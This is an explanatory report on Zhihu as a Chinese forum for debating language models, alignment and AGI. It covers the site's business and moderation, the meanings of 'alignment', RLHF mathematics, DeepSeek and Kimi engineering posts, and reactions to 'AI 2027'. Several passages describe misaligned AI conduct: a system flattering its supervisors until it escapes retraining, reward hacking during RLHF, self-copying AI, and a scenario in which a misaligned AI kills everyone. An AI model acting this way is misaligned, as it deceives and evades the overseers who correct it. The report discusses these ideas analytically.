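# Zhihu as a Chinese forum for debate on large language models, AGI and AI alignment

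## What Zhihu is and how AI is discussed there

Zhihu (知乎, literary Chinese for "do you know?") is a question-and-answer website where people in China regularly argue about artificial intelligence in public. A user posts a question, other users write competing answers, and readers vote on them. Zhou Yuan, Li Shenshen and Huang Jixin founded the site, which opened to the public in January 2011 after a short closed test. Zhou still runs the company from Beijing. Foreign journalists tend to call it China's Quora, and the two sites do have a similar format.

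Most of Zhihu has nothing to do with AI. People ask about illnesses, exams, salaries and films, and the company earns most of its money from paid content, including a large library of short fiction. But AI has had a following there for years. Users discuss robotics, self-driving cars and above all large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained to predict text and then to follow instructions and do tasks. According to Zhihu's *2025 Annual Report*, users were actively discussing these topics well before the recent surge of interest in open-source models, and the people posting include scholars, entrepreneurs, engineers and developers. This is the company's own description of its community to shareholders, not a survey of who posts.

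### Size and ownership

By the end of June 2026, users had posted about 993 million pieces of content, and 81.5 million people had posted at least one, according to Zhihu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The total had passed one billion by the end of September, the financial news site 金融界 reported in *知乎三季度营收6.59亿元基本持平，营销服务收入同比增长5%重回正增长* (2026). Both counts are broad. Zhihu counts each question, answer, article, video, group or live stream as a "piece of content", according to its *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2025), which contains its annual filing to American regulators. The 81.5 million includes people who posted once and never returned.

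Monthly active users would be a better guide, but the latest annual average is for 2024. Zhihu (2022) reported 101.6 million for the first quarter of 2022. The average was 105.3 million in 2023 and fell to 83.0 million in 2024, according to the company's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). In its reviews of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Zhihu called the number stable but gave no figure. The measure counts devices that open the app and logged-in visitors to the website, so it misses anyone who reads in a browser without an account.

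Zhihu reported that 73.2% of its active users were under 30 in December 2025 and 51.5% six months later, while the share of women fell from 59.6% to 46.8%. Such large shifts in half a year seem more likely to come from a change in how Zhihu counts users than from a change in its audience. Neither set of figures is much help in guessing who reads the AI threads.

Zhihu listed its shares in New York in March 2021. It added a Hong Kong listing a year later because a dispute between American and Chinese authorities over audits had made it possible that Chinese companies would have to leave American exchanges, as Caixin explained in *Facing Uncertainty in U.S., Chinese Q&A Platform Zhihu Turns to Hong Kong* (2022). The Hong Kong sale brought in HK$834 million, about 38% less than the planned maximum. The 26 million shares on offer came from early investors, according to Xu (2022), in *Chinese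 Q&A Site Zhihu Kicks Off Dual Primary Listing in Hong Kong*. Trading there began on 22 April 2022. Both exchanges require Zhihu to publish regular reports about itself in English, which is useful to outsiders.

### How a question turns into a debate

When a developer releases a new model, somebody posts a question about it, usually 如何评价 ("How do you evaluate") followed by the model's name. The person asking tags the question with topics. Each topic has its own page, and people who follow it can find the question in their feeds. Users can also invite particular people to answer.

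Answers to a Zhihu question appear one below another on the same page. Each user can post one answer per question and edit it later, so an opinion posted on a model's launch day may have changed since. Readers vote each answer up or down and argue in the comments beneath it. Companies and research groups can open organisation accounts, so a model's developer can answer a question about its own model, directly above or below its critics' answers.

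Zhihu ranks answers largely by votes, but it has also long used a ranking algorithm, TopicRank. In 2025 it built on this with its Trustworthy Content Model, which combines AI with signals from users. By mid-2026 Zhihu had put an LLM at the centre of this assessment. The system checks claims against outside evidence, weighs how the community has reacted, promotes what it rates as professional and trustworthy, and limits the spread of what it rates as poor. An LLM therefore affects which opinions about LLMs people see on the site. Zhihu does not give the weights in these reports. An answer at the top of the page has done well with both the people who voted and the ranking system, but it doesn't necessarily represent the majority view of Chinese engineers or of the country.

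Zhihu also certifies some writers. In the first half of 2026 it added two categories of certification, one for achievements in research and professional competitions and one for open-source technology projects. The second suits AI well, because much of the relevant expertise belongs to people who maintain widely used code and may not hold an academic post.

A question that draws enough attention reaches the trending list (热榜), which ranks questions from the whole site and can bring in readers who don't follow any AI topics. Longer technical writing often appears in columns (专栏), which are series of articles that a user or organisation publishes outside the question format. Users usually publish translated essays and equation-by-equation explanations of papers as column articles.

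A great deal of Chinese writing about AI appears on the messaging app WeChat, where each article comes from one account. Readers get it by subscribing or from a friend, and the account's owner can choose which comments to display. Anyone who disagrees at length has to publish a separate article on a separate account, and readers of the first may never see it. On Zhihu, a rebuttal appears on the same page as the answer it disputes and can rank above it, so a Zhihu question is unusually good for finding out what people disagree about. But answers compete for votes, which favors confident or funny ones, and whoever words the question sets the terms for everybody. Zhihu's own columns don't show disagreement this way because, much like WeChat articles, they have one author and no rival answer in view. Many authors post the same text in both places.

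### Rules, and guesses about self-censorship

Some of the limits on speech on Zhihu are documented. TechNode (2018), an English-language outlet covering Chinese technology, reported that on 2 March 2018 Beijing's internet regulator ordered app stores to remove Zhihu for seven days because it had failed to clear out "illicit information". People who already had the app could keep using it. Zhihu responded by reserving the right to disable comments or review them before publication, and it used both software and human moderators. In December 2021 the Beijing office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, ordered the company to correct practices that had allowed unlawful information to be published.

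Until the summer of 2023, Zhihu users could answer questions with even their account names hidden. On 7 July, Zhihu announced that the next version of its app, due a week later, would remove this option. Users could put their names on their old anonymous posts, according to TechNode's *Chinese Q&A platform Zhihu no longer allows users to post anonymously* (2023). On the same day, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules against online bullying that would require platforms to prohibit chat groups that allow inappropriate anonymous posts. The timing suggests pressure from the regulator, but does not prove that it asked for this change.

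Users can still write under pen names, but each account gathers a history that colleagues can recognise. Later in 2023, the big social platforms went further and required their largest accounts to disclose real names. TechNode's *Influential bloggers lose anonymity on China's social platforms* (2023) reported that the requirement began with accounts of more than 500,000 followers, and it mentioned Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Douyin. Few machine-learning engineers are likely to have that many followers, so the end of anonymous answers probably matters more to people who write about AI.

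The best measurement of how Zhihu's ban on anonymous posting affected users concerns answers about health, not AI. *The Cost of Accountability* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared users who had posted anonymously before the ban with users who never had, and tracked both groups before and after it. The formerly anonymous users wrote fewer health answers that told a personal story, and their answers drew fewer upvotes and comments. The loss of personal narrative accounted for about 36% of the fall in upvotes. The ban may also discourage employees of AI laboratories from explaining what is wrong with their laboratory's latest model, but the study did not measure this, and people hiding an employer have different reasons for silence from people hiding an illness.

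Beijing Radio and Television Station, a state broadcaster, holds 1% of Zhizhe Tianxia, one of the Chinese companies through which Zhihu operates. Zhihu describes the broadcaster as a "third-party minority shareholder". Any claim that this stake affects what people may post about AI is, again, an inference.

The same caution applies to views that seem to be missing. If few answers criticise the government's AI policy, users may have held back, moderators may have removed the posts, the ranking system may have buried them, or the subject may bore people. Outsiders have trouble telling which explanation is right, partly because few pages are archived. Zhihu has blocked the Wayback Machine, the public archive of web pages, since September 2022, according to Archive Team's *Zhihu*, a page by volunteer web archivists. Without an archived copy, there is often no way to show that an answer existed.

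### Zhihu's own stake in AI

Zhihu also sells AI, invests in it and supplies it with text. In April 2023 it introduced Zhihaitu (知海图), an LLM developed with the Beijing start-up ModelBest, which it first used to summarise answers to trending questions. Dahai Li, formerly Zhihu's chief technology officer, runs ModelBest and sits on Zhihu's board. In June 2024 Zhihu launched Zhida (知乎直答), a search service that answers users' queries and cites the Zhihu posts it draws on. In early 2025 Zhihu integrated Zhida with DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek that anyone could download and run.

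Many users now regularly use Zhida and the site's other AI search tools. AI searches rose from about 12% of all searches on Zhihu to 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the business reporter 毕 (2026), in *知乎砸15亿元布局AI，还投资了DeepSeek，CEO：不会影响主营业务*. Zhihu says it wants AI to lead people to the original posts, not replace them, but readers may not click through. Those who read only the summary miss the disagreement among users that sets Zhihu apart from WeChat.

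Zhihu's plans for 2026 rely heavily on specialists. It wants more professional writers on the site and has begun to sell "expert data solutions" to AI developers, a business that first brought in revenue in the first half of the year and that Zhihu calls early-stage. It also runs a data platform for outside programmers. These plans and products give the company a commercial reason to want long, expert posts and to advertise them. 金融界 reported from the third-quarter results that long posts about AI quadrupled in a year and that the number of writers from other fields who joined in rose by 172%. Without the underlying counts, these figures show growth but not how many posts or writers were involved.

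Zhihu also has an indirect stake in DeepSeek. In September 2026 a Zhihu subsidiary agreed to commit RMB 1.5 billion to a new AI investment fund, subject to shareholders' approval, according to Zhihu's *Major Transaction Subscription of the Fund* (2026). That is about 35% of the cash and short-term investments Zhihu held at the end of that month. Zhihu has no say in what the fund buys. In November it disclosed that the fund had bought a low-single-digit percentage of DeepSeek and that its own share of the fund was below 30%, according to TechNode's *Zhihu discloses indirect investment in DeepSeek through fund* (2026). Zhihu's effective holding is therefore around 1% of DeepSeek or less. The purchase came too late to have influenced the many arguments about DeepSeek on the site in 2025. It is relevant to readers of newer threads, though any link between the investment and the ranking of answers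 would be speculation.

### Three words that shift in translation

On the November earnings call, Wang Han, Zhihu's new president and chief financial officer, said that in the "AGI era" specialists' knowledge was at last being properly valued, and that there was finally AGI willing to pay for it. 毕 quoted the remark without comment. The wording is odd in English, because AGI (artificial general intelligence) normally means an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and such an AI would be unlikely to buy expert data. Wang was presumably talking about companies that build AI.

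People often use the term "AGI" loosely, and the Chinese translation encourages this. The standard translation is 通用人工智能, but 通用 is also the everyday word for "general-purpose". A company that announces 通用人工智能 as its goal may mean a machine as capable as a person, or it may mean one model that can write, translate and code, which has existed for years. Readers can't judge a forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain date until they know which meaning the writer intended.

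The term "large language model" causes fewer problems. Chinese writers usually shorten it to 大模型 ("large model"), which can also refer to systems that generate images or video because it omits the word for language.

Alignment (对齐) is the hardest of the three terms to interpret. In English-language writing on AI risk, it means making an AI system pursue what people intend. In much Chinese technical writing, 对齐 means the stage of training that makes a model helpful and inoffensive, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people prefer. The larger problem of aligning systems more capable than the people who supervise them is called superalignment (超级对齐). Engineers also use 对齐 for matching images to text, and office workers use it for getting colleagues to agree. A Zhihu user who complains that a model is badly aligned may therefore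 fear that it will one day deceive its developers, or may only mean that its answers are rude.

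## Alignment ideas reach Zhihu, to 2024

The term 对齐 (alignment), in the broad sense of getting powerful AI systems to pursue what people intend, came into Chinese mostly through translation, while its narrower use for a stage in training an LLM came from the work of building these models. Outsiders can check very few original Zhihu posts from these years. Most of the record consists of English-language forum threads and texts that authors put on their own websites, so histories of the early discussion on Zhihu depend heavily on second-hand accounts.

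### The translators

Zhu Xiaohu translated the Alignment Newsletter, a highly specialised publication that Rohin Shah started in 2018 as a PhD student at Berkeley. It summarised new research each week, with an opinion on each item. Even in English it had only about 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the newsletter. The Chinese issues appeared on the newsletter's own website. Zhu may also have posted them on Zhihu, but no copy there has been confirmed.

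Zhu also founded a small research group, CSAGI, which worked on "ontological crises". For example, an AI may have a goal that refers to solid objects, and then learn a physics in which solid objects are no longer basic. It is then unclear what the goal should mean. The group approached the problem through model theory, a branch of mathematical logic. CSAGI was short of money, and by the spring of 2023 its website no longer worked.

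Concordia AI (安远AI) attracted more attention. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* describes it as an independent Beijing organisation working on AI safety and governance, with Brian Tse as founder and chief executive. Concordia publishes articles on Zhihu through an organisation account. In 2022 one of its analysts reported that it had recently finished the first lecture series on alignment in China. The speakers included Shah and Paul Christiano, an American researcher who helped to invent RLHF. Concordia translated a batch of alignment texts to advertise the lectures, but the analyst did not say which texts or where they appeared.

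Books also helped spread these ideas. The Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, carried endorsements from Huang Tiejun and from the chair of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's best-known AI laboratories.

No Zhihu translation of work by Christiano, the AI company Anthropic or Eliezer Yudkowsky has been confirmed from this period with a translator and a date. Yudkowsky is the American writer who did most to popularise the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. A translation of his Harry Potter fan fiction existed by 2023 and reportedly got good reviews, but the novel is about reasoning well, not alignment. The Zhihu column on how Anthropic trains its model Claude dates from 2026.

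### Were they mostly expatriates?

In April 2023 a writer living in China under the pseudonym Lao Mein argued on LessWrong, an English-language forum about rationality and AI risk, that all this activity amounted to very little. Lao Mein thought it was wishful of some Western readers to take China's draft rules on generative AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit the technology. People in China were instead talking about how badly Baidu's chatbot compared with ChatGPT. Lao Mein had also looked through the Chinese forums on AI safety and found mostly expatriates and people living abroad, who wrote in English and repeated or translated Western ideas.

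One reader objected that the post had no links and almost no evidence. Another asked which forums Lao Mein meant. Lao Mein's reply narrowed the claim considerably. The forums were invitation-only and belonged to a group called Tianxia, and Lao Mein admitted that finding native Chinese discussion would probably take more digging. Because most members were expatriates and all had joined by invitation, the forums were unlikely to give a different impression.

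Another reader pointed to Concordia's Zhihu page as a sign of activity. A Chinese reader who had left the country described an interview on AI safety with the magazine 三联生活周刊. The interview had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. The view count is stronger evidence than the comments, which the account's owner could have selected. Supporting Lao Mein's view, a former data-science student at Tsinghua University remembered no mention of AI safety there in 2020.

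Concordia's page shows that a Chinese organisation was publishing on Zhihu for Chinese readers, but this addresses only half of the complaint. Concordia mostly introduced ideas from abroad, which is what Lao Mein said everyone was doing. Settling the matter for Zhihu would require answers posted there before April 2023 in which ordinary users argued about AI risk in their own terms, and nobody in the thread produced any.

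Such writing also appeared elsewhere in China. Years before ChatGPT, Ding devoted *ChinAI Newsletter #14* to a translation of a long essay on superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, both members of a committee that advises the government on AI, published an article with colleagues on the risks of AGI. Neither was an expatriate, though they took their list of possible countermeasures from *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces the public comments of three Chinese scientists over several years and finds them broadly sensible but sometimes vague on details.

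Lao Mein wrote about the subject again in May 2023, in *AI Safety in China*, and guessed that 10 to 20 people had jobs in AI safety there. Most were foreigners, and most belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much alignment research. Fewer than ten people worked on technical alignment. "There is no Chinese Eliezer Yudkowsky," Lao Mein added in the comments. One critic blamed the language barrier and expected Chinese readers to be about as receptive as Western ones once somebody presented the arguments well. Another noted that prominent Chinese figures had just signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

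Even if the guess was right, it was about employment, and many people who argue about AI on Zhihu do something else for a living. Research also changed quickly. In October 2023 a group at Peking University released a large survey of alignment. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese version, followed. It was written for beginners, quoted the extinction statement in its opening lines, and came with a website of tutorials. Concordia counted at least thirteen notable Chinese laboratories that had posted safety papers over the previous year.

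The charge of repetition has held up better than the one about expatriates. Cognitive Revolution's later *Nathan Goes to China* describes Chinese safety papers as close to one-to-one counterparts of Western ones. For example, it pairs a 2024 Chinese paper on AI systems that copy themselves with work by the American group Palisade. Some of this repetition is normal, since laboratories everywhere test one another's results, but it does suggest that Chinese researchers had joined a debate in which others had chosen the questions.

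### Alignment as a stage of training

Engineers encountered 对齐 ("alignment") differently, as a stage in training LLMs. *大模型偏好对齐中的DPO和PPO方法* (FesianXu, 2025), a tutorial by a member of WeChat's search team who also writes a Zhihu column, explains that after its initial training an LLM can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. Developers fine-tune it on sample answers so that it learns to respond to requests in a suitable format. They then apply 偏好对齐 ("preference alignment"), which is meant to bring its answers closer to people's values and intentions and to the task at hand. The copy cited here, on the programmers' website CSDN, dates from April 2025, but the training sequence it describes was already familiar by 2023. The tutorial also cites research suggesting that fine-tuning on sample answers mostly teaches format, a kind of memorising, and that preference alignment does more to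 help a model handle new requests.

RLHF is the best-known way to carry out this stage. People read a prompt and two answers, then choose the better one. Choosing is easier than scoring each answer, and different people may give the same answer different scores.

A second model, the reward model, then learns to give every answer a score, r. In the most common version, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls a Bradley-Terry reward model, the scores predict people's choices:

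P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any difference between scores into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when they differ by 3.

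The scores start out as guesses. For each recorded choice, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the answer the person picked. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the total penalty over many thousands of comparisons, and the choices that the model gave a low probability change the scores most.

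Finally, the LLM itself practises. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the LLM tends to discover strange text that scores well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

average score − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, with scores of 2 and 1, and the original model gives each half the time. With β at 1, the optimal LLM gives A 73% of the time. With β at 0.5, it gives A 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives A almost always, although more than a quarter of people would have preferred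 B.

Alignment in this sense is a procedure, so an engineer can say that it took three weeks or that it made a model worse at mathematics. It doesn't involve deception or loss of control. Chinese laboratories' safety work in 2023 fitted this usage. According to Concordia, they relied mainly on variants of RLHF, and their published tests mostly covered truthfulness and toxic content.

### Systems that could outgrow their supervisors

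Yudkowsky would find it odd to call alignment finished after three weeks. *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everybody, has a separate section on the technical difficulties of alignment, which concern systems far more capable than a chatbot. RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, so a sound proof and a persuasive but faulty one get the same score if people can't tell them apart. Worse, a system that understood the arrangement could earn excellent scores by giving its supervisors what they wanted to see for as long as they had the power to retrain it, and then stop doing so.

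Christiano shares the concern but has been more hopeful about a solution. One of Christiano's proposals, iterated distillation and amplification, begins with a person and a modest AI assistant. The person splits a hard question into parts and gives them to several copies of the assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the team's results directly and more quickly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new assistant. In principle, each new assistant is more capable than the last, and its supervisor has help that is nearly as capable as it is. Yudkowsky published a critique that included Christiano's replies. A central objection was that a large team of assistants may understand things that none of its members does, and then the members' good intentions might not carry over to the team.

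Christiano helped create RLHF, the technique that made 对齐 ("alignment") an everyday engineering word, but he used "alignment" for a problem that RLHF leaves open. Ji and colleagues fit both meanings into one scheme. "Forward alignment" covers training a system to behave well, which includes RLHF, while "backward alignment" covers checking whether the training worked and governing the system afterwards. A Zhihu reader who knew the word only from RLHF tutorials would have met only forward alignment.

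### Superalignment

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to align superintelligence. The team was to use 20% of OpenAI's computing power. Center for AI Safety's *AISN 14* explains that OpenAI distinguished superintelligence from AGI, which refers to performing well across a wide range of tasks.

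The team, which one member informally called the "notkilleveryoneism" team, planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human expert, run it on enormous computing power, and have it do most of the work. The team meant to use AI systems to help people judge answers they couldn't judge unaided, to search models automatically for bad behaviour and its causes, and to train some models badly on purpose to see whether its tests caught them. It gave itself four years. Critics thought the plan was circular, because somebody would have to trust the first AI researcher before it had solved the problem of how to make AI trustworthy. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, objected to the whole plan and wanted OpenAI to stop building such systems.

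OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Leike resigned hours after Sutskever, Hetzner (2024) reported on 15 May in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*. OpenAI at first seemed to be handing the team's work to John Schulman, another senior researcher, but by 17 May it had disbanded the team. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running forum post on the departures, quotes Leike as saying that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's "core priorities" and that the disagreement had reached breaking point.

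There is no confirmed Zhihu answer about this with an author and a date, though someone there probably asked, given how readily users discuss OpenAI. The nearest documented Chinese response is *Value alignment is a pseudo concept*, an essay by Wang, a senior researcher at Tencent's research institute, which has no known connection with Zhihu. The essay opens with the two resignations, then attacks the idea of alignment itself. Wang argues that humanity is not a single subject with one set of values, and that alignment does not run only from people to machines.

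### Paperclips at the Zhihu bar

On the evening of 15 November 2024, Zhihu hosted an open-microphone session that touched on some of this, with guests including the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the AI researcher Liu Zhiyuan. The topic came from a popular Zhihu question, "What moment made you feel like the world had a bug?" One speaker later published the text of a talk given there as *Zhihu Academic Bar Talk*.

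Most of the talk was about AI as a simulator of the world. Sutskever came up in an anecdote about prediction, not as a safety researcher. The speaker claimed that an unnamed trading firm had predicted Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI in 2023 ten days early, partly because Sutskever had not reposted any of OpenAI's tweets for two months. The speaker gave no evidence for the story.

Towards the end, the speaker turned to alignment in its wider sense and described the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips eventually turns all the matter in the universe into paperclips, people included. The speaker concluded that a single goal is dangerous, and argued that an AI that learned from all of Zhihu's users, with their different values and ambitions, would not chase one goal to the extreme. The speaker added that many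 such AIs could form a kind of ecosystem. The argument flattered Zhihu, which was holding the event, and the speaker also praised Zhida, the company's AI search service, for drawing on users' varied answers.

Like Wang's essay, the talk starts from the fact that people disagree about what matters. *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, a later paper by the philosopher Xu Yingjin, starts there too. Xu wants AI to protect the harmless preconceptions that make cultures different while screening out harmful prejudice, which Xu defines as a preconception that someone clings to despite striking counterexamples. Xu doubts that LLMs can tell the two apart, because they learn from how people behave and not from how people arrive at their beliefs.

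The speaker's proposal has a more basic difficulty. A paperclip maximiser could learn a great deal about human values by reading every answer on Zhihu and still pursue only paperclips. Even when a reward model captures people's preferences accurately, RLHF can easily lose their variety. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. A reward model that fits those choices exactly scores A about 0.41 higher. In the toy case above, with β at 0.1, the LLM then gives A 98% of the time. With β at 1 it would keep the 60–40 split, but only because the original model gave both answers equal probability.

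## DeepSeek, Kimi and the "AI 2027" thread, 2025

In 2025 DeepSeek used Zhihu to publish an account of its engineering, and an engineer at Moonshot AI, the Beijing laboratory behind the Kimi models, answered a question there about a model Moonshot had just released. Both had a ready audience on Zhihu, where "How to evaluate the DeepSeek R1 and R1-Zero models?" was among the top ten questions of the year, according to Deep News' *Zhihu Releases 2025 Top Ten Questions* (2025). The list also covered subjects outside AI, such as how Chinese astronauts had grilled chicken wings aboard their space station without splattering oil.

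### What DeepSeek spends in a day

On 1 March 2025, at the end of a week of open-source releases, DeepSeek published an overview on Zhihu of how it ran its V3 and R1 models for the public. The same overview was on GitHub that day, according to 智东西 (2025), a Chinese technology outlet. The Zhihu version drew nearly 600 comments and more than 5,000 likes, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The details here come from press reports and an unofficial English translation, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025).

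V3 and R1 are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). All the experts still have to be in memory, so DeepSeek spreads them over many machines, with only a few on each GPU, the chip that does the calculations. Each expert then receives tokens from many users at once, which keeps the GPU busy. But the machines have to send one another data constantly, and an expert that receives too many tokens can delay the rest. DeepSeek hides the transfer delay by sending data while the GPUs are calculating, and tries to balance the load among them.

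Over 24 hours at the end of February, users sent the system 608 billion tokens and it generated 168 billion. The Decoder reported that a cache of earlier work covered 56.3% of the input, and that DeepSeek moved idle machines to research and training at night. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU per hour, the day cost $87,072, equivalent to running about 1,800 GPUs for the full 24 hours. If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have taken in $562,027, for a profit of 545% of the cost. Profit margin is normally a share of revenue, which would make it about 85%, though The Decoder used the term for the 545% figure.

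DeepSeek's real income was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave a discount at night. The cost figure covers only GPU rent, not salaries or the training of new models. The disclosure supports the conclusion that DeepSeek could run R1 for far less than its list price. That is narrower than Pandaily's view that the disclosure verified the commercial feasibility of DeepSeek's approach.

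### Why Kimi K2 has more experts and fewer attention heads

Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025 (Willison 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). The model has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K2 Base*). People who compared its settings with those of DeepSeek-V3 found few differences. Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer at Moonshot, explained those differences in a Zhihu answer soon after the release. This report uses an English translation of his answer, which was made by Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, and links to the original.

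Liu began by disclosing a part in building K2 and joked that "every parent thinks their own baby is the cutest." Before training K2, Moonshot had tested many alternative designs, and the best only matched V3's. K2 was already going to be larger than V3 and use a newer training algorithm, Muon, and the team did not want a third unproven ingredient. So Moonshot kept DeepSeek's design and adjusted only its settings. It wanted K2 to be better at predicting text without exceeding V3's training and running costs, which were already about as much as a small company could afford.

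The biggest change raised the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384. Moonshot's experiments showed that adding experts kept improving predictions even when the number of parameters used per token stayed the same.

The extra experts slow K2 down when it writes, but not when it reads a long prompt. K2 reads many tokens together, so its speed depends on how fast the GPU can calculate. The extra experts don't add to that work, because each token still uses the same number of parameters. K2 writes one token at a time for each user, so its speed then depends on how fast the GPU can fetch parameters from memory, and more experts mean more parameters to fetch.

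Liu compared the two models with their experts spread over 128 GPUs. Each GPU holds two of V3's experts or three of K2's, plus one "shared" expert that every token uses. That comes to about 7.5 GB for V3 and 10 GB for K2.

To win back the 2.5 GB, Moonshot halved the number of attention heads, the parts of the model that look back over earlier text, to 64. This cut the attention parameters from 10 billion to 5 billion and saved 5 GB on every GPU, because each one keeps its own copy. At one byte per parameter, which Liu's saving implies, the sums are:

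| Parameters each GPU fetches while writing | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.5 GB | 10 GB |
| Attention | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| Total | 17.5 GB | 15 GB |

On these figures, each GPU fetches 14% less data for K2 than for V3, even though K2 has about 50% more parameters. Halving the number of heads also reduces the work of comparing every token in a prompt with every other. This work grows with the number of heads times the square of the prompt's length, so K2 can read a prompt about 41% longer than V3 can for the same amount of it. Liu cared about this because programming and other agent tasks involve very long prompts.

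Using fewer attention heads makes K2's predictions slightly worse. Liu called the loss tiny compared with the gain from the extra experts but gave no figure for either. Running K2 at home also requires storing the whole model, which Willison measured as a 958.52 GB download.

Moonshot also made two smaller changes involving the router. The router sent too many tokens to some experts in K2's first layer, so Moonshot built that layer without experts. Moonshot also dropped DeepSeek's method of sorting experts into groups to even out the work among GPUs, which lets the router choose more freely. Liu's reason was that Moonshot spreads K2 across so many GPUs that each holds at most one expert. That would take at least 384 GPUs, so the comparison on 128 is an illustration, not a measurement of Moonshot's service. The comparison also leaves out the time GPUs spend exchanging data. Liu claimed only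 that K2 costs no more than V3 once that time is included, and warned readers with different chips not to copy the settings blindly.

Liu, an engineer at DeepSeek's competitor Moonshot, took the scheme for spreading experts over GPUs from DeepSeek. Liu's public answer justifying K2's design listed DeepSeek's March overview of its own system, published four months earlier, as a reference. Outsiders can check part of the answer against K2's public settings, but they have to trust Moonshot about the designs that failed.

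### A thread about the end of the world

On 4 April 2025 a Zhihu user asked, "How do you evaluate a former OpenAI researcher's AI 2027 predictions?" The researcher was Daniel Kokotajlo, who the day before had published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years, with several colleagues (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025). In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research and builds superintelligence in 2027, while China steals an American model and tries to catch up. In one ending a misaligned AI kills everyone with a bioweapon, and in the other a small American committee gets AI aligned just in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

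The record of the thread is a summary in a survey of Chinese coverage posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that month. The survey reports at least 36 answers, 238 followers and 155,480 views. It paraphrases a handful of answers in English, without vote counts, so readers can't tell which opinions were popular.

Hu Yiming placed the forecast within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" among people around OpenAI. The name refers to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Hu accepted that AI might advance quickly but questioned the scenario's assumptions about how difficult alignment is. It is unclear from the summary whether Hu thought alignment was easier or harder than Kokotajlo and colleagues assume. An easier problem would make the ending in which everybody dies less likely, but if alignment is harder, it is unrealistic to expect a committee to solve it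 within months.

Hu also warned against developing AGI behind closed doors. This is mostly an objection to a policy, since OpenBrain could keep its models secret even if that were unwise. Zhang Shengwu addressed the forecast more directly, arguing that unstable international politics and human behaviour could change the timetable or the outcome of alignment in ways the scenario does not fully capture. A war or a panicked government could delay AGI by years. But Zhang would need to explain why politics would slow AI down, since rivalry between the two countries speeds it up in the scenario.

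Trisimo Cui Simo and Zhao Ling dismissed the forecast as "semi-science fiction" and suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. They may have been right about the motive, but people who want to change policy can also make accurate predictions. The science-fiction label fairly describes the form, since Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately wrote a concrete story and called it one of many possible futures. But the label counts against the forecast only if critics identify a step in the story that wouldn't happen.

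The title probably encouraged some of this. In November 2025 *AI 2027* added a note saying that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. A critic who argued that 2027 was probably too early would have agreed with *AI 2027*.

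Arima Kana stayed critical but took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo had been right before. This is also an argument about the author, but a record of accurate predictions, unlike a motive, is evidence about whether the next prediction will be accurate. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Kokotajlo's earlier piece, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as reading like a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so his praise is not independent, and one good forecast about chatbots is limited evidence about superintelligence.

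The most common complaint was that "AI 2027" cast China as the villain. One commenter wondered why former OpenAI people would hate China when, by the commenter's unsourced figure, 28% of OpenAI were Chinese immigrants. Others wanted Beijing to take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States.

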